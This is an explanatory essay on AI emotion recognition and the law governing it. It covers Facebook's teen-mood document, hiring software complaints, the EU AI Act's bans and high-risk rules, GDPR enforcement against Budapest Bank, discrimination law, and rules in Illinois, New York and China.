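Chatbots already infer distress from text. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can alert a parent when the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. If the system misses these signs, the teenager could die, and a false alarm could reveal a private conversation to a parent the teenager fears.

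### Facebook and the moods of Australian teenagers

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document by two Facebook executives in Australia. According to the paper, they wrote that Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "worthless", or needed a confidence boost. The document covered 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14.

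Facebook told the newspaper it had opened an investigation. It then called the report misleading and said, "Facebook does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state." The company said that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used them to target advertisements.

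This reply accepts that the analysis existed and denies only one use of it. Advertisers could still find aggregated data useful. If teenagers tend to feel insecure on certain days, a cosmetics company can advertise on those days without knowing how any particular teenager feels.

The dispute reopened in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She said the company could detect when a teenage girl deleted a selfie and let advertisers promote beauty products to her at that moment. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the testimony false. Her account contradicts Facebook's 2017 statement, which had ruled out the targeting of individuals.

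### Wrong readings, repeated stereotypes and accurate manipulation

The most obvious harm is that someone is denied a job or help because of a wrong reading. In a related case, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in March 2025 against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion. The complaint alleges that an automated interview handled her speech badly, and that she was rejected and then advised to practise active listening. Both companies rejected the claims. The case concerns speech recognition, but software that infers warmth or enthusiasm from a voice could misjudge the same applicant for the same reason.

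A stereotype does more damage when many organisations use the same software. Interviewers judge the same person differently, so an applicant with an unusual face or voice has some chance of meeting an employer who understands her. Suppose five employers interview a woman, and each interviewer independently has a 20% chance of mistaking her manner for hostility. The chance that all five make the mistake is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead use the same software, with the same 20% chance of error, and it judges her manner the same way each time, the chance that all five make the mistake is 20%.

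Accurate readings can harm people as well. Mohammad (2021), in a list of fifty ethical considerations for emotion recognition, warns that the technology could help governments suppress dissidents and help campaigns manipulate voters. Better accuracy would make both easier and would also help a seller work out when Maria is easiest to persuade. Most technical remedies for bias do not address these harms.

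Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) asked 395 American adults to describe the benefits and risks of emotion inference at work. About a third saw no benefit to themselves. In an article about the results, Andalibi, one of the researchers, reported that 51% mentioned privacy, 36% feared that employers would accept incorrect inferences, and 33% feared unjust decisions about their jobs. Participants expected people already marginalised by race, gender, disability or mental health to suffer most from bias and stigma. Some said they would change their behaviour, which would make their expressed emotions an even poorer guide to what they felt.

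The sample was only partly representative, and most participants were imagining a system they had not used. The percentages cover only people who mentioned each concern in an open-ended answer, so the true share with each concern is probably higher.

### What counts as emotion recognition in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, probably has the most detailed rules on the subject. It defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural traits, such as face, voice, heart rate or typing rhythm.

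To apply the Act to a particular product, one can ask four questions in order:

1. Does the system use biometric data? If not, it is outside the definition.
2. Does it infer an emotion or intention? Software that only registers a smile, or detects a physical state such as pain or fatigue, is also outside.
3. Does it infer the emotions of people at work or in education? If so, the Act bans it, except for medical or safety reasons.
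4. Does it infer emotions anywhere else? Then the system is legal under the Act, but it is "high-risk", and people have to be told about it.

Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, explains that the law treats expressions and emotions differently, so software may report that a job candidate is smiling but may not conclude that she is happy.

The first six rows of this table use examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and from the law firm CMS's summary of the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on practices the Act bans. The last two rows apply the same definition to emotional profiles.

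| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre infers its staff's anger from their voices | Banned | The staff are at work |
| A call centre infers its customers' anger from their voices | High-risk | The ban does not protect customers |
| A watch infers its wearer's mood from heart rate and voice | High-risk | Both are biometric data |
| A camera detects that a driver is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |
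| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | Not emotion recognition | It infers nothing from the smile |
| An employer infers anger from written messages | Not emotion recognition | Text is not biometric data |
| A chatbot infers loneliness from messages and user memory | Not emotion recognition | It uses only text |
| An app assumes that a 60-year-old Portuguese woman is anxious | Not emotion recognition | It uses only demographic facts |

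The definition doesn't cover the app in the last row, which relies only on a stereotype. It would cover a system that combined the same stereotype with her face, because that system would use biometric data.

### Why the definition stops at text

The exclusion of text comes from the law's definition, not from how the technology works. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, EPIC listed text, audio and video as material that software uses to identify emotions. There is a practical case for excluding text, since a law that covered all of it could treat a program that sorts product reviews into pleased and annoyed as high-risk. People also have more control over their words than over their faces.

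But the limit produces odd results at work. An employer may not infer Maria's anger from how fast she types, because typing rhythm is biometric, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from inferring it from what she types. A call centre could perhaps stay outside the ban by transcribing its agents' calls and analysing only the words. If it gave the audio to a language model instead, it would have trouble proving that the model had ignored the tone of voice.

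According to the Commission's draft, AI companions that work through language are not high-risk as a category, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls could be. A user might therefore gain legal protections by switching from typing to talking mid-conversation.

Other parts of the Act still apply to text. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, neither of which depends on biometric data. AI tools for recruiting and managing workers are classed as high-risk, so an employer who scores staff by the mood of their emails may have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In the EU, this would now prohibit much of what Wynn-Williams described.

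### The ban at work and in education

Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission approved draft guidelines on it two days later. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that people express emotions differently across cultures, and even the same person does so differently at different times, so the systems have limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Barrett and colleagues criticised the evidence on facial expressions in the same terms in 2019. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't refuse her employer's camera as easily as a shopper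 can leave a shop.

Only the second reason explains the ban's limits. If the science is too weak for a call centre to judge its agents' emotions, it is also too weak to judge those of the customers on the same calls, yet the ban covers only the agents.

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, reports that the ban covers recruitment, virtual workspaces and admission to schools and universities. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that it also covers probation periods. These rules would prevent the university in the earlier example from inferring students' distress from their faces and voices on calls with their tutors, unless an exception applied.

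The exceptions are narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the medical exception allows therapeutic uses only in certified medical devices and does not cover monitoring staff for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. Under both, the use must be strictly necessary, and the organisation can't reuse the data for another purpose. Concern for student welfare would therefore not be enough to let a university keep its distress detector.

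It is unclear whether the ban covers software that infers intentions, such as a tool that infers from a worker's face in meetings that she is planning to resign, because the definition of emotion recognition mentions intentions but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point open. It is also uncertain whether the ban covers a product with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that also labels the speakers' moods. A shop may use cameras to detect customers' emotions, but it has to make sure that it isn't tracking its employees as well.

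### Duties outside work and education

Since 2 August 2026, any organisation that uses an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a message shown to players before a computer game starts, telling them that a camera is capturing their emotions. The duty also applies to software that analyses recordings afterwards, though police use can be exempt.

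A notice doesn't have to explain why the organisation wants to know how people feel, although data protection law may require that. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal system legal. A sign at a shop's door might satisfy the duty to notify people without giving customers any choice except to leave.

The guidelines apply the same duty to software that guesses age or gender from biometric data, so the duty is relevant to a design like Spotify's. Inferring age or gender from someone's voice or face is not high-risk in itself, according to the Commission's draft. Under the Act, inferring ethnic origin is high-risk, and inferring an individual's race, religion or sexual orientation is banned. Companies may find it hard to distinguish race from ethnic origin. If a company already has the user's age and gender from a form, none of these rules on biometric categories apply.

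The high-risk duties are much more demanding, but they do not apply yet. A provider will have to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep records, test accuracy and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses on the same list. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says the regulation did not delay any rule that already applied.

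One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Without standards, a company has no agreed way to show that its emotion recogniser is accurate enough, or that its errors are similar enough across groups.

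The amended Act also has a large gap for older products. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could release an emotion recogniser in November 2027 and sell it to private customers for years without meeting those duties, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. It seems strange to discourage companies from redesigning these systems when their training data go out of date.

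Some high-risk uses can be exempt from the duties if the software performs only a minor or preparatory task. Emotion recognition will seldom qualify because, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, this exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The Digital Omnibus may also make audits easier. Developers often can't measure bias without sensitive data such as ethnicity, whose use European law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary. A company with a text-based emotion model could now use this permission.

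### Data protection law and the Budapest Bank decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any kind of personal data, including the written messages, demographic facts and stored memories that the AI Act's definition leaves out.

Three of its concepts matter most for emotional profiles. "Profiling" means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their health, interests or behaviour, and an emotional profile is a clear case. Profiling is allowed if the company has a valid legal basis and tells people about it, but anyone can insist that a company stop profiling them for direct marketing.

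"Special categories" are types of data with extra protection, including health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not emotions. A prediction that Maria is depressed would almost certainly count as health data, but a note that she was annoyed on Tuesday would not. A note that she has been lonely for months is harder to classify. Biometric data count as a special category only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely, so data from a camera that reads expressions without recognising anybody may not get this protection. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the mismatch with the AI Act, which has no such condition.

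The GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This limited companies' argument that the rule didn't apply if a human made the final decision. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose "enthusiasm" scores largely determine which applicants an employer interviews.

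In one case under these rules, Budapest Bank recorded calls to its customer service line and used software to analyse them for keywords and signs of emotion. The software then ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to phone back. The bank's assessment had identified the processing as high-risk, but its privacy notice did not properly explain it to callers.

In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles. It fined the bank 250 million forints, well over €600,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voices. The authority also criticised the bank for not weighing its employees' interests separately, since they depended on it for their jobs. Lawmakers later gave a similar reason for the AI Act's workplace ban.

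The authority ruled against the bank even though, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. This suggests that the GDPR can also restrict emotion inference from text, at least when a company doesn't tell people what it is doing. The AI Act, by contrast, would have allowed the bank to analyse customers' voices, subject to its high-risk and transparency rules.

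### Discrimination law and true averages

Discrimination law protects people regardless of the kind of data used. Many countries forbid employers to treat people worse because of sex, race, religion, disability or age, and often also forbid neutral-looking practices that put one of these groups at an unjustified disadvantage. A hiring tool that misread more women than men as hostile could break such a law whether it used faces, emails or a demographic profile.

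Two court rulings suggest that using even an accurate group prior could be illegal. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a city department that took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The court accepted the average but ruled against the department, because the law protects individuals and many women don't live as long as the average man. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums. Neither case concerned emotion, but the sex difference in life expectancy is much better documented than any in research on who feels angry, so an employer would find it hard to defend using a gender prior for anger.

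The main weakness of these laws is that an applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can complain, and she seldom learns that software has labelled her hostile. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, although workers can still bring such cases themselves.

### Illinois, New York and China

In the United States, most rules that bear directly on emotion inference are state laws, and Illinois has several. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and lets people sue for violations. Since 2020, another Illinois law has required employers to explain any AI analysis of a video interview and get the applicant's consent. Employers who rely solely on such analysis to choose whom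 to interview in person must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, which can help officials detect disparities.

In August 2025 Illinois also barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The ban applies to therapy whatever kind of data the AI analyses, so it covers a client's written messages as well as her face.

Elsewhere, lawmakers have required companies to infer distress. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services that went further, requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

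These rules respond to a real danger, since a companion that ignores a suicidal message could contribute to a death. They also make accuracy across groups more urgent. A company could have a detection procedure and still miss many of its Black users in distress if it relied on the verbal signs of depression that Rai and colleagues found only in white Americans' posts.
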